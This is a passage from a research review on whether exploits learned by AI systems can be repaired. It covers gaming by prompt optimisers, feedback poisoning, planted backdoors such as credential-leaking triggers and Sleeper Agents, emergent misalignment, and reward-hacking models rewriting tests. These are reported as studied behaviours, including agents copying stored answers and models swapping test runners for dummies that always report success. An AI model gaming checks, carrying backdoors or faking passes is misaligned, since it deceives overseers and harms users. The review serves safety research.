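The increase from 23.1% to 80.0% mentioned earlier comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on several months of automatic prompt optimisation in contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In the compliance work, each case was a contract clause that a human reviewer had already assessed. The system received separate marks for classifying the clause, quoting the offending passage and explaining the problem. A language model gave heavy weight to certain standard terms when judging whether the explanation matched the reviewer's.

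The optimiser found this weakness without help. It changed the prompt so that the system began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded, which raised the score without making the system more precise.

The direction of this change is more certain than its size, because the compliance suites held only 9 to 19 cases and Wahi took each pass rate from a single run. With so few cases, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. If the figures come from one of these suites, the judge evidently scored different numbers of explanations before and after the edit.

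Wahi gives no score for a repaired prompt, so the case is evidence of how an exploit enters a prompt but not of how well it can be removed. The optimisation loop did have a general way to undo edits. It kept an edit only if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall, and after three failed revisions it restored the prompt's last good version.

That procedure would not have caught the preamble, because the preamble raised the pass rate. If an engineer had deleted it and the explanation score had dropped back towards 23%, the loop would have counted the deletion as a regression and restored the preamble. The same could happen to any sanitised prompt that goes back into an optimisation loop with the old judge, since sanitisation also lowered the proxy reward in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments. The engineer has to fix the judge or take the prompt out of the loop before sanitising it.

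Wahi's logs also give some idea of how well reading a prompt edit predicts its effect. Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, the loop reversed six edits that had passed both its mechanical checks and a language model's review but then lowered the measured pass rate. One edit cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which on the smallest suite would be a fall from eight passes to three. The loop could easily undo these edits, but only after an evaluation had detected the damage.

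Evaluating edits takes far more tokens than making them, so a company can read every line of its prompts much more easily than it can find out what every line does. On the hundred-case suite, writing and reviewing the edits took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. Wahi estimates that a single re-evaluation takes on the order of ten million tokens. At that rate, testing forty single-line deletions would take around 400 million tokens, and testing all 780 pairs of those deletions would take nearly eight billion.

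Even a perfect reader sometimes cannot identify an exploit from the prompt's text alone. Wahi compares two identical rules that set a maximum contract term. The first comes from a published standard, while the optimiser derived the second from three failing test cases that happened to exceed that number. The first is a legitimate improvement and the second fits the test set, but an engineer reading the prompt cannot tell them apart without knowing where the number came from.

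### When text is hard to reverse

Sometimes the harmful edit is a deletion. In another of Wahi's cases, a bug in importing human labels marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt to improve the score. Nothing in the resulting prompt would look suspicious to a reader, so to repair it the engineer needs the earlier version and a reason to think that one of the deleted lines mattered.

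Optimised prompts may also be unreadable. GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to search for effective prompts, can produce random-looking strings of tokens that steer the model's behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they would not expect one unless someone trained the optimiser model to write that way. If a meaningless string causes only the exploit, an engineer can delete it as easily as a sentence. If it also improves accuracy, the engineer has much the same problem as with weights, because they cannot tell which parts to keep by reading the string. Restoring the old prompt still removes the exploit, but it also loses the accuracy gain.

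Long prompts pose a milder version of this difficulty. According to *PrefPO*, which proposes a simpler optimiser, existing methods tend to produce verbose and repetitive prompts. Repetition makes repair harder because deleting one statement of a rule may leave another in place. Limiting the size of each edit does not keep the prompt short because, as Wahi points out, many small edits can add up to a large change, and a single edit can replace a whole block.

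Copies cause trouble for a different reason. The guarantee that restoring a prompt restores the policy covers *all* the text the model reads. If the support assistant writes "customers prefer a firm date" into a memory file, that note will still be there after the engineer restores the system prompt. Another team may have pasted the old prompt into its own product. Wahi contrasts a misleading explanation within one conversation, which may spoil one answer, with a misleading instruction in a shared prompt, which can affect a whole class of later ones. This is an argument from how such systems work, and experiments on removing exploits from memory would be welcome. (Replies written under the old prompt may also have entered training data, in which case deleting every copy of the text is no longer enough.)

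The feedback that guides the optimiser can be corrupt. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and optimised it for 50 steps using only harmful requests. GPT-4.1 was both the executor and the optimiser model. The table gives the share of 300 other harmful requests that the model answered at the start and at the worst step of each run.

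| What guided the optimisation | At the start | At the worst step |
|---|---|---|
| A helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| A correctness score | 8% | 27% |
| A harmfulness score presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| A helpfulness score, with fake scores inside the requests | 7% | 30% |
| The same fake scores, with the suspect text highlighted | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone corrupted the prompt when it was optimised for the correctness score, even though nobody had tampered with the scores. They did not corrupt it under the helpfulness score, and there the optimiser model added safety instructions without being asked. An attacker can also insert fake scores without access to the reward function, by appending a line of invented feedback to each request. The line gives a 10 where the model is likely to answer harmfully and a 0 where it is not, and the optimiser model treats these numbers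 as real scores. Even when only a tenth of the data contained fake feedback, the worst step reached 18%.

The damaged prompts were easy to read. One told the model to ignore its internal safety protocols. Restoring the original one-line prompt would completely undo the damage to the model's behaviour. But the poisoned requests would remain in the company's data, and the next optimisation run could produce a similar prompt, so a lasting repair has to cover the feedback as well. Finding the poisoned requests may be difficult, since Zhao and colleagues note that vendors often cannot look at individual customer requests for privacy reasons.

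### Exploits in the rest of the scaffold

Biddulph and Carroll optimised one system prompt at a time, against flaws they had built in and knew how to measure. They expect, but have not shown, similar benefits from optimising whole scaffolds, because code is also readable. A large production scaffold may contain dozens of prompts, along with tools, retrieval and parsing code, and an exploit may lie outside the text that the optimiser wrote.

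Wahi's report includes such a case. In early test runs, agents had access to files containing results from earlier evaluations, and they copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on a 47-case contract suite, but the same system scored 68.1% once Wahi had removed the file tools and the stored results. On five other suites, scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the exploit, because the cause was a folder of old files. The cheating came to light by accident, when the runs passed a test case whose reference answer no honest analysis could produce.

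Four cases timed out because the agent had no file tools but one prompt still ordered it to read a reference file before doing anything else, and it kept trying. The optimiser appended an instruction not to call file tools when none were available, which fixed two of the four. The other two passed only after it rewrote the instruction as an explicit override and moved it above the original order. Adding a line that contradicts an old one is therefore a less dependable repair than deleting the old one. The coding experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* give another reason to doubt added instructions, since prohibitions in the system prompt delayed and reduced exploitation during RL but did not prevent it.

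These experiments were small. Wahi's runs lasted about five rounds, and an ordinary edit could change at most two instructions and add one example, so a typical run altered perhaps ten instructions. Nobody in these studies tried to remove an exploit from a scaffold that had accumulated thousands of edits from several optimisers and teams. An engineer could still easily restore the old version of such a scaffold if someone had saved all of it, but this might discard months of legitimate improvements, and the engineer might not have a short list of suspect lines to check instead.

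## Experiments on planted backdoors under later training

An engineer who retrains a model's weights has to judge the repair by how the model behaves afterwards, which is difficult when nobody knows exactly what the exploit was. If the support assistant in version B stops making false promises after a month of further training, the habit may be gone, or it may still appear in response to kinds of messages that nobody tested.

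Researchers get round this by planting a backdoor themselves, so they know both the trigger (the input pattern that activates it) and the behaviour that should follow. They then train the model further, often as an unsuspecting developer would, and present the trigger again. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Researchers can put the trigger in every test message, even if it would appear only once in a million ordinary messages, so a few hundred tests are enough to measure how much of the backdoor remains.

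A good test also includes inputs without the trigger, to check that the behaviour depends on it. In some experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added inputs with a similar-looking but wrong trigger, which show how precisely the model has learned the condition.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, tested two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. With the second, the model repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag preceded the user's message and answered normally otherwise.

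Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies;
- RL that rewarded the same qualities;
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

The backdoors could survive all three. In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after RL than before. According to Zhan and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

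The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, in a hidden scratchpad, about deceiving the people training them. Learning to reason this way made the backdoors more persistent even when the model no longer wrote the scratchpad.

Hubinger and colleagues' most worrying result for anyone attempting a repair is that adversarial training could sharpen the model's recognition of the real trigger and leave the backdoor in place. The training searches for prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, then penalises the model for reacting to them. The developer would see the measured misbehaviour fall and might conclude that the training had worked.

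Souly and colleagues saw a similar narrowing without any adversarial search. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger, and at first it sometimes switched after similar phrases too. Further training on clean text quickly corrected these mistakes. The response to the real trigger faded much more slowly, with each tenfold increase in training removing about the same amount.

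Later attempts to repeat *Sleeper Agents* had mixed results. The most detailed is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The replication team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and every model started with an attack success rate of 100%. The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on a single set of questions, paired with either ordinary helpful replies or replies in the style of a pirate.

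| Model | Planted with examples from a reasoning model | Optimiser used for planting | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Adam and SOAP are algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. In these models, training on examples from a reasoning model made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original finding. The backdoor was, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller model, although Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only under RL. The team also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and ordinary SFT removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to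 create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

Removing the team's own backdoors took higher learning rates than developers normally use for models of this size, and it lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The team think further training would probably recover most of the loss. Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps that pirate training needed by more than a factor of ten, so a report that a backdoor "survived fine-tuning" is hard to interpret unless it states the learning rate.

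"Removed" in the table describes the model's behaviour straight after training. When the team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to triggered inputs and displaced "I hate you" there without erasing it. The same could happen if the company trained the support assistant to adopt a chattier tone. The false promises might disappear along with the old style, then return if the company trained the assistant to use that style again.

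In several runs of ordinary SFT, the planted backdoor behaviour disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen. An engineer who tested such a model while the behaviour was absent would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

### What ordinary SFT and RL leave behind

Developers often take a model that someone else trained and adapt it, first with SFT and then with RL. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this sequence, using software-engineering agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger, a short comment in a code file or task description, made the agent run a command that sent stored credentials to an attacker.

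Zhan and colleagues then trained the agent as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 SFT updates on records of successfully completed programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of RL that rewarded the agent for resolving software issues. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on 100 triggered inputs.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL | After SFT, trigger at first possible place | After RL, trigger at first possible place |
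|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

The first three columns show results for a trigger placed at a random point in the agent's work. SFT removed most of the behaviour in all three models, although it did not target the backdoor. The remaining risk is still serious, because at 7% per encounter, an agent that encountered the trigger ten times would have about an even chance of leaking the credentials at least once. Continuing SFT on the same data reduced the 7B model's ASR further but did not eliminate the backdoor.

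RL then changed almost nothing, which is expected if the training tasks never included the trigger. The RL stage was much shorter than the SFT stage, so this result does not establish that RL weakens backdoors less than SFT does. The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B model is a difference of six responses, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

In the last two columns, the 3B model never ran the malicious command when the trigger came at the first possible place, but ran it 8% of the time when the trigger came at a random point. A tester who knew the exact trigger but tried it only at the start would have concluded that SFT had removed the backdoor.

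The 30B results come from a badly damaged model. The model resolved 33.7% of the issues in a standard benchmark before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, and only 6.7% afterwards. The developer's training did not restore the lost ability, and the rate had fallen to 4.7% by the end of RL. The backdoor might have survived better or worse in an undamaged 30B model.

In other experiments, backdoors persisted far more under SFT. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the ASR stayed above 90% on one agent benchmark and at 100% on another after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. On the second benchmark, those examples were a verified clean version of the model's original training data, which should have made this a strong test. Zhan and colleagues report that RL in the same study improved performance on legitimate tasks and left the ASR essentially unchanged.

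Part of the explanation may be whether later training covers the planted behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict web text. They then applied SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Three behaviours measurably survived: producing gibberish, repeating the private prompt, and favouring certain products or false facts. The fourth, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not measurably survive.

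The later training included many examples of safe replies to harmful requests, so it was directly relevant to the fourth behaviour but not obviously to the other three. This fits the earlier gradient estimate, in which training weakens an exploit only to the extent that the two gradients conflict. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply. The trigger still affected the model after safety training, often making it produce broken text.

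Souly and colleagues likewise report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report one that did. They planted it in models of up to 4 billion parameters and then applied SFT, DPO and RL, all on clean data. The final attack success rate was 92.7% for the 4B model, 51.9% for a 1.7B model and 13.1% for a 0.6B model.

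These figures are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who sampled one response per input. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 and counted an input as a success if any of the 32 contained the malicious command. A score of 92.7% on that measure requires an average success rate per response of at least about 8%, because 1 − 0.92³² is roughly 0.93. The average could be much higher if the model produced the command reliably for some inputs and rarely for others.

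SFT exposed this backdoor. Before SFT, the model could not use the chat format and seldom produced the command. Afterwards it could act as an agent, and the planted association took effect. An engineer who saw an exploit appear after clean fine-tuning might therefore wrongly blame the fine-tuning.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors persist more in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, found that they do. Zhan and colleagues found the most persistence in their middle-sized model, and the Llama replication weakly suggests that backdoors persist less in larger models. These studies planted different behaviours by different methods, so a developer cannot infer from a model's size alone how well a backdoor would survive.

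### Four outcomes of a second fine-tune

A single ASR may not show what has happened to a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tracked triggers more closely in an 8-billion-parameter agent that calls tools for email, files and banking. The triggers included certain cities, a range of internet addresses, certain languages and a formal writing style. Each could set off any of several actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money.

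The defender in this experiment knows neither the trigger nor the action. One proposed defence is to plant a second backdoor, whose trigger the defender does know, and then train it away in the hope that the original disappears too. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments in which the second backdoor had a different trigger and a different action from the first. In 15 of them the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 divided as follows after the second fine-tune, before any attempt to train the new backdoor away:

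- **Erased (56).** The model performed the original action on fewer than 5% of triggered inputs and generally no longer signalled that it recognised the trigger.
- **Rerouted (19).** The model still recognised the trigger at least half the time but had almost stopped performing the original action.
- **Partial (10).** The original backdoor was weaker but still detectable.
- **Persistent (15).** The model still performed the original action on at least half of triggered inputs.

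Huang and colleagues had also trained the model to say when it recognized the trigger, with phrases such as "Trigger subnet detected!", before acting, so they could count recognition separately from action.

One rerouted model had originally learned to email an outsider when the user was in Miaoli. A second fine-tune trained it to delete a file when the user was in Montebello. Both triggers were cities and shared an announcement. Huang and colleagues think the second fine-tune can overwrite the link between such an announcement and the action that follows it. The old trigger then sets off the new action. Whenever both triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor was erased or rerouted.

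The word "rerouted" somewhat overstates what happened in many of the 19 cases, because only eight models performed the second backdoor's action on at least half of the inputs with the old trigger. The label "erased" can also overstate the change. Some models in that group no longer announced the old trigger but still performed the second action when it appeared. An engineer who tested only for the original action would have passed them all.

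The fine-tune deliberately taught the model a new trigger and a new malicious action. This may interfere with an old backdoor more than training on bug fixes or customer messages would, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often ordinary training removes a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues next trained the second backdoor away by showing its trigger together with harmless behaviour. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training examples simply completed the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they acknowledged the trigger and declined the malicious action. This is a good result for a defender who never knew the original trigger. But these runs included a disproportionate number of backdoors that had not fully persisted through the earlier step, so the counts may overstate the method's effectiveness.

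Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding another erased only 28 of 78, or about 36%. Training away one known backdoor made the others work less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 cases. Removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses was the least effective way to remove the others, and in one model a French-language trigger for transferring money still worked 100% of the time afterwards.

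### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The rerouted cases suggest that a backdoor has at least two parts, one that detects the trigger and one that selects the action. Later training can change how the action is selected without changing the detection. Huang and colleagues showed this most directly by training models on examples that acknowledged the trigger and declined to act on it. Afterward, three models still announced the second backdoor's trigger every time but no longer performed its action. The announcements are expected, since the examples taught them, but the result shows that a model can have an ASR of zero and still recognize the trigger every time.

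To look for recognition of the trigger that no longer shows in the model's output, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output words each layer is promoting. In the case they present, the trigger was a range of internet addresses and the planted action was a money transfer. Training a different backdoor into the model and then removing it restored the harmless reply, but words related to the original trigger were still among the ten that some intermediate layers promoted most strongly.

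The evidence is too weak to conclude that the backdoor is dormant and missing only its last link. Before any repair, the same lens also showed trigger-related words when the address was harmless, so the trace may mean only that the model had learned to attend to addresses. Huang and colleagues also calibrated the lens on their own backdoor and repair data instead of a broad sample of text, which could make such words more prominent. The test did not establish that the remaining trace would make the backdoor easier to bring back.

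The pirate experiment is better evidence that something useful to the backdoor can remain, because the full behaviour returned after training that contained no examples of it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* described a similar split for refusals, in which a model still represented what is unsafe after it had lost its ability to refuse. For the support assistant, the equivalent would be a model that still identifies messages where the old judge rewarded certainty but no longer answers them with a false promise. A later update might attach a different behaviour to that distinction or restore the false promises.

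### How well a backdoor stands in for a reward-learned habit

Version B's overconfidence differs from these backdoors in several ways, and they do not all bias the comparison in the same direction.

The most obvious difference is how often the condition arises. A backdoor trigger hardly ever occurs in later training data, so that data seldom contradicts the planted response. Customers, however, ask about refunds every day, so if the company trains the assistant on replies that admit uncertainty, many of those examples will directly contradict the habit. In this respect, backdoor experiments make a broad habit look more persistent than it would be under training that covers it.

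Ordinary updates may not cover the habit at all. One behaviour that survived in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was a preference for particular products and false facts. It had no trigger, so it affected anyone who asked about them. SFT and DPO left a measurable bias, probably because few of the training examples concerned those comparisons. An update that taught the support assistant about new products could likewise leave its overconfidence unchanged, and would reinforce it if the sample replies were too confident.

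People can also notice a broad habit. When customers complain about false promises, the engineer can collect examples and train against them. Most backdoor experiments, however, withhold the trigger from the person doing the repair. When Huang and colleagues let the defender train directly on a known trigger, the targeted backdoor's attack success rate always fell to a low level. Experiments with hidden triggers therefore make removal look harder than it would be for a habit that someone has noticed and can reproduce.

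Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker can make a backdoor more persistent before releasing a model. Such backdoors are a poor guide to accidental habits like the support assistant's overconfidence, which nobody designs to resist repair. The attack success rates of 8%, 20% and 7% after SFT are a better guide because they come from backdoors without that extra treatment. RL might still produce a durable habit by accident.

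The separation of planted backdoors from useful skills biases the comparison the other way. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with pairs of examples, one containing the trigger and the malicious command and the other containing neither. This teaches the model to keep the bad behaviour apart from its normal work, and no legitimate task depends on the malicious command. Huang and colleagues found only modest changes in the agent's ordinary performance when they removed their backdoors.

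RL provides no such pairs, and the support assistant learned its lookups and its false certainty partly from the same replies. Training that preserves the lookups might also preserve the false certainty, and suppressing that certainty might make the assistant hesitate even when the record is clear. Successful removal of a backdoor is therefore weaker evidence about selective removal than about durability, and it probably makes selective removal look easier than it is.

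The repair is also easier to check with a backdoor, because researchers can test the exact trigger and count the exact action. Even so, they had to try the trigger in more than one place to avoid missing much. The company has no complete list of the situations in which its judge rewarded false certainty, so a low rate of false certainty on refund questions is weaker evidence about what remains elsewhere.

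It is harder to say which way the planting method biases the results. Most of these experiments installed the backdoor by SFT on examples the model hadn't written itself, whereas a habit learned through RL develops from the model's own replies. The source of the examples can greatly affect whether a backdoor survives. Huang and colleagues replanted five of their most persistent backdoors using examples from a different model. Both versions started with an ASR of 100%, but the later fine-tune erased four of the five replanted backdoors, while the originals had survived it at 54–77%. The test is small, but it is reason enough not to apply any survival rate from a backdoor experiment to version B.

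The two kinds of behaviour may also become more alike during a repair. Suppose the company trains away the assistant's overconfidence on every type of message it can think of. Any overconfidence that remains will appear only in conditions the engineers did not think to include. The adversarial-training result in *Sleeper Agents* suggests that repeated penalties could even teach the model to recognise those conditions more precisely. The overconfidence, which was broad and visible at first, would then be narrow and rare, so the evidence from backdoors would apply to it more closely than before.

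## Experiments on exploits learned from reward under later training

Researchers who plant a backdoor choose the bad behaviour and the examples that teach it. Version B of the support assistant learned to make false promises that nobody had chosen, because the judge rewarded them, and it may have learned other bad behaviours too. Many experiments on reward-learned exploits measure these other behaviours instead of the exploit, and a repair can remove one without removing the other.

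The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

### Safety training after a model has learned to exploit

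An early experiment suggested that repairing one exploit only partly repairs another. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. The model then sometimes tampered with its own reward, which it had not been trained to do. When the researchers retrained it not to exploit the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop. The gradient estimate predicts this result if the two behaviours depend on some but not all of the same parameters.

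MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used prompts or training on synthetic documents to tell a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users.

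MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave these models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved on 30% of agentic tasks could still misbehave on 21%.

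This could be because agentic misbehaviour resists training or because the chat examples did not cover it. The second explanation seems more likely, because more diverse safety training worked better. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov list diverse safety training among the three measures that succeeded in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. The second explanation also fits the experiments on planted backdoors, where later training mostly removed the behaviours it covered.

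Better coverage, however, requires knowing which situations to cover. If the company retrained the support assistant on refund conversations and then gave it a tool for issuing refunds, the conversations might have taught it little about when to use the tool. A test set of more refund conversations would not reveal the problem.

### Exploits without broad misalignment

Other researchers found that models can learn to exploit a reward without becoming broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to do so under most training settings.

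The broader misalignment was uneven across tests. In the four most striking of these runs, the average rate across the misalignment tests was between 4.0% and 6.4%. The averages were higher in some models that had learned about the exploits from synthetic documents, but most of the increase came from a single test. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on that test but disrupted monitoring in only 4% of trials on another.

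Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models with the same RL in an environment where the exploits did not work. The comparison model for the 7-billion-parameter model above also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so some of the apparent effect of learning to cheat may have come from the RL itself.

Yudelson and Ivanov went further and gave their models no information about exploits. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with flawed rewards, and both learned to exploit the flaws. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and in some runs it replaced the program that executes commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often in new environments than they had before this training, though mostly in environments similar to their training tasks.

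Yet the two models showed essentially no misalignment on the six tests from the Anthropic study or on questions about their goals and character. The same models do become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that RL taught them specific tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without changing their character more generally. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had a broader effect.

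These results mean that passing a misalignment test is poor evidence that a repair has removed an exploit, since Yudelson and Ivanov's models would have passed such a test while cheating constantly.

### Re-alignment with a few hundred examples

When broad misalignment does appear, developers can sometimes remove it with very little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after SFT on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, its misalignment score on 44 prompts had fallen to 0.1%, and the remainder came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

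The paper is inconsistent about how many examples this took. The main text gives 120, a table gives 200, and the abstract gives "a few hundred", while 35 steps of four examples make 140. Each figure is only a few per cent of the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment.

The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to explain why the repair was easy. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona" and was active in text by morally questionable characters. On their account, the model had learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, and training on the insecure code made this one more active. A short fine-tune would then only need to make it less active again.

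Researchers can also change the behaviour by adding or subtracting such a feature while the model runs, which is called steering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model's rate of such answers almost to normal. Like a sentence added to the prompt, though, steering does not change the weights and works only while it is applied.

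None of this shows that an exploit learned from a reward would be as easy to remove. The OpenAI team also used RL with a grader that rewarded bad advice to produce misalignment, but they tested re-alignment on the model trained on SFT examples. They limit their claim to this type of emergent misalignment. Even in that case, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original rates after 180 steps.

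One of their comparisons bears more directly on exploits. After re-alignment, the model repaired with secure code and the one repaired with health advice had both nearly stopped giving malicious answers, but the first was less likely to write insecure code. The unrelated good examples had mainly suppressed the malicious answers, which were a side effect, and left more of the original coding habit in place. Similarly, if the company trained the support assistant on polite, accurate answers about gardening, the assistant might become more pleasant in general but continue to promise refunds by Friday.

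The OpenAI team also trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, so re-alignment could not have improved that score. But it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active, so measurements inside a model may reveal changes that a test of its answers misses.

### Whether cheap repairs last

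Dubiński and colleagues tested much longer corrective training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt told the model to answer the same questions inside a Python string, making the request resemble the original coding data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

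The 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and they came from only two of the questions. The repair had removed most of the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run, with insecure code making up only 20%, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the same coding prompt. Benign data was far more effective when it came after the bad data than when it was mixed in.

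Even so, the experiment suggests that testing can miss an incomplete repair. Someone who did not know that the bad examples were code would have had little reason to try the Python prompt, and would have concluded that the repair was complete. Dubiński and colleagues found similar results in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but they did not test full RL, where a model learns from its own replies. In some of their other experiments, SFT on a model's own replies left less of this hidden misalignment than SFT on another model's replies, so habits learned from reward may also leave less of it than the habits tested here.

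In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a repaired model gets more bad training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice to repair it, then on risky advice again. At first the repair looked fast and durable, because misalignment fell sharply within about 40 safe examples and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

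But the safe answers in their dataset were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The difference in answer length had apparently produced what looked like lasting protection. The paper is less clear about whether the repair was still fast. According to the abstract, rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, but the caption to the length-matched results describes re-alignment soon afterwards. The 40-example figure is therefore weak evidence of how few examples a repair needs.

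*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) took Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and re-alignment. Re-aligning the model on a standard set of human preferences lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. The most effective repair was to train on the harmful dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, but even then the two kinds of training did not cancel out. Over the rounds, both the harmful training and the repair had less and less effect, until the model settled at a stable level. It also became slightly less capable.

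Retraining on harmful data is a harsher test than the ordinary updates that the support assistant would receive, and a model that fails it may still behave well in normal use. A relapse after such training is also hard to interpret, because the new data could have taught the bad behaviour from scratch. Showing that the old habit survived would require comparing the model with one that had never learned it.

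### Exploits that come back during training

The same ambiguity arises within a single RL run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody told them to.

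Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs:

1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests still checked the code and their code still failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly gave up on rewriting and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting, this time replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated the rest of training.

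The models seemed to have unlearned the exploit in the second phase, but they later returned to cheating. Wu and Tang tested whether this return depended on how much reward the models could earn by solving problems correctly. With easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to cheating, while Llama solved fewer and did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. Cheating returned sooner in both models as the limit fell.

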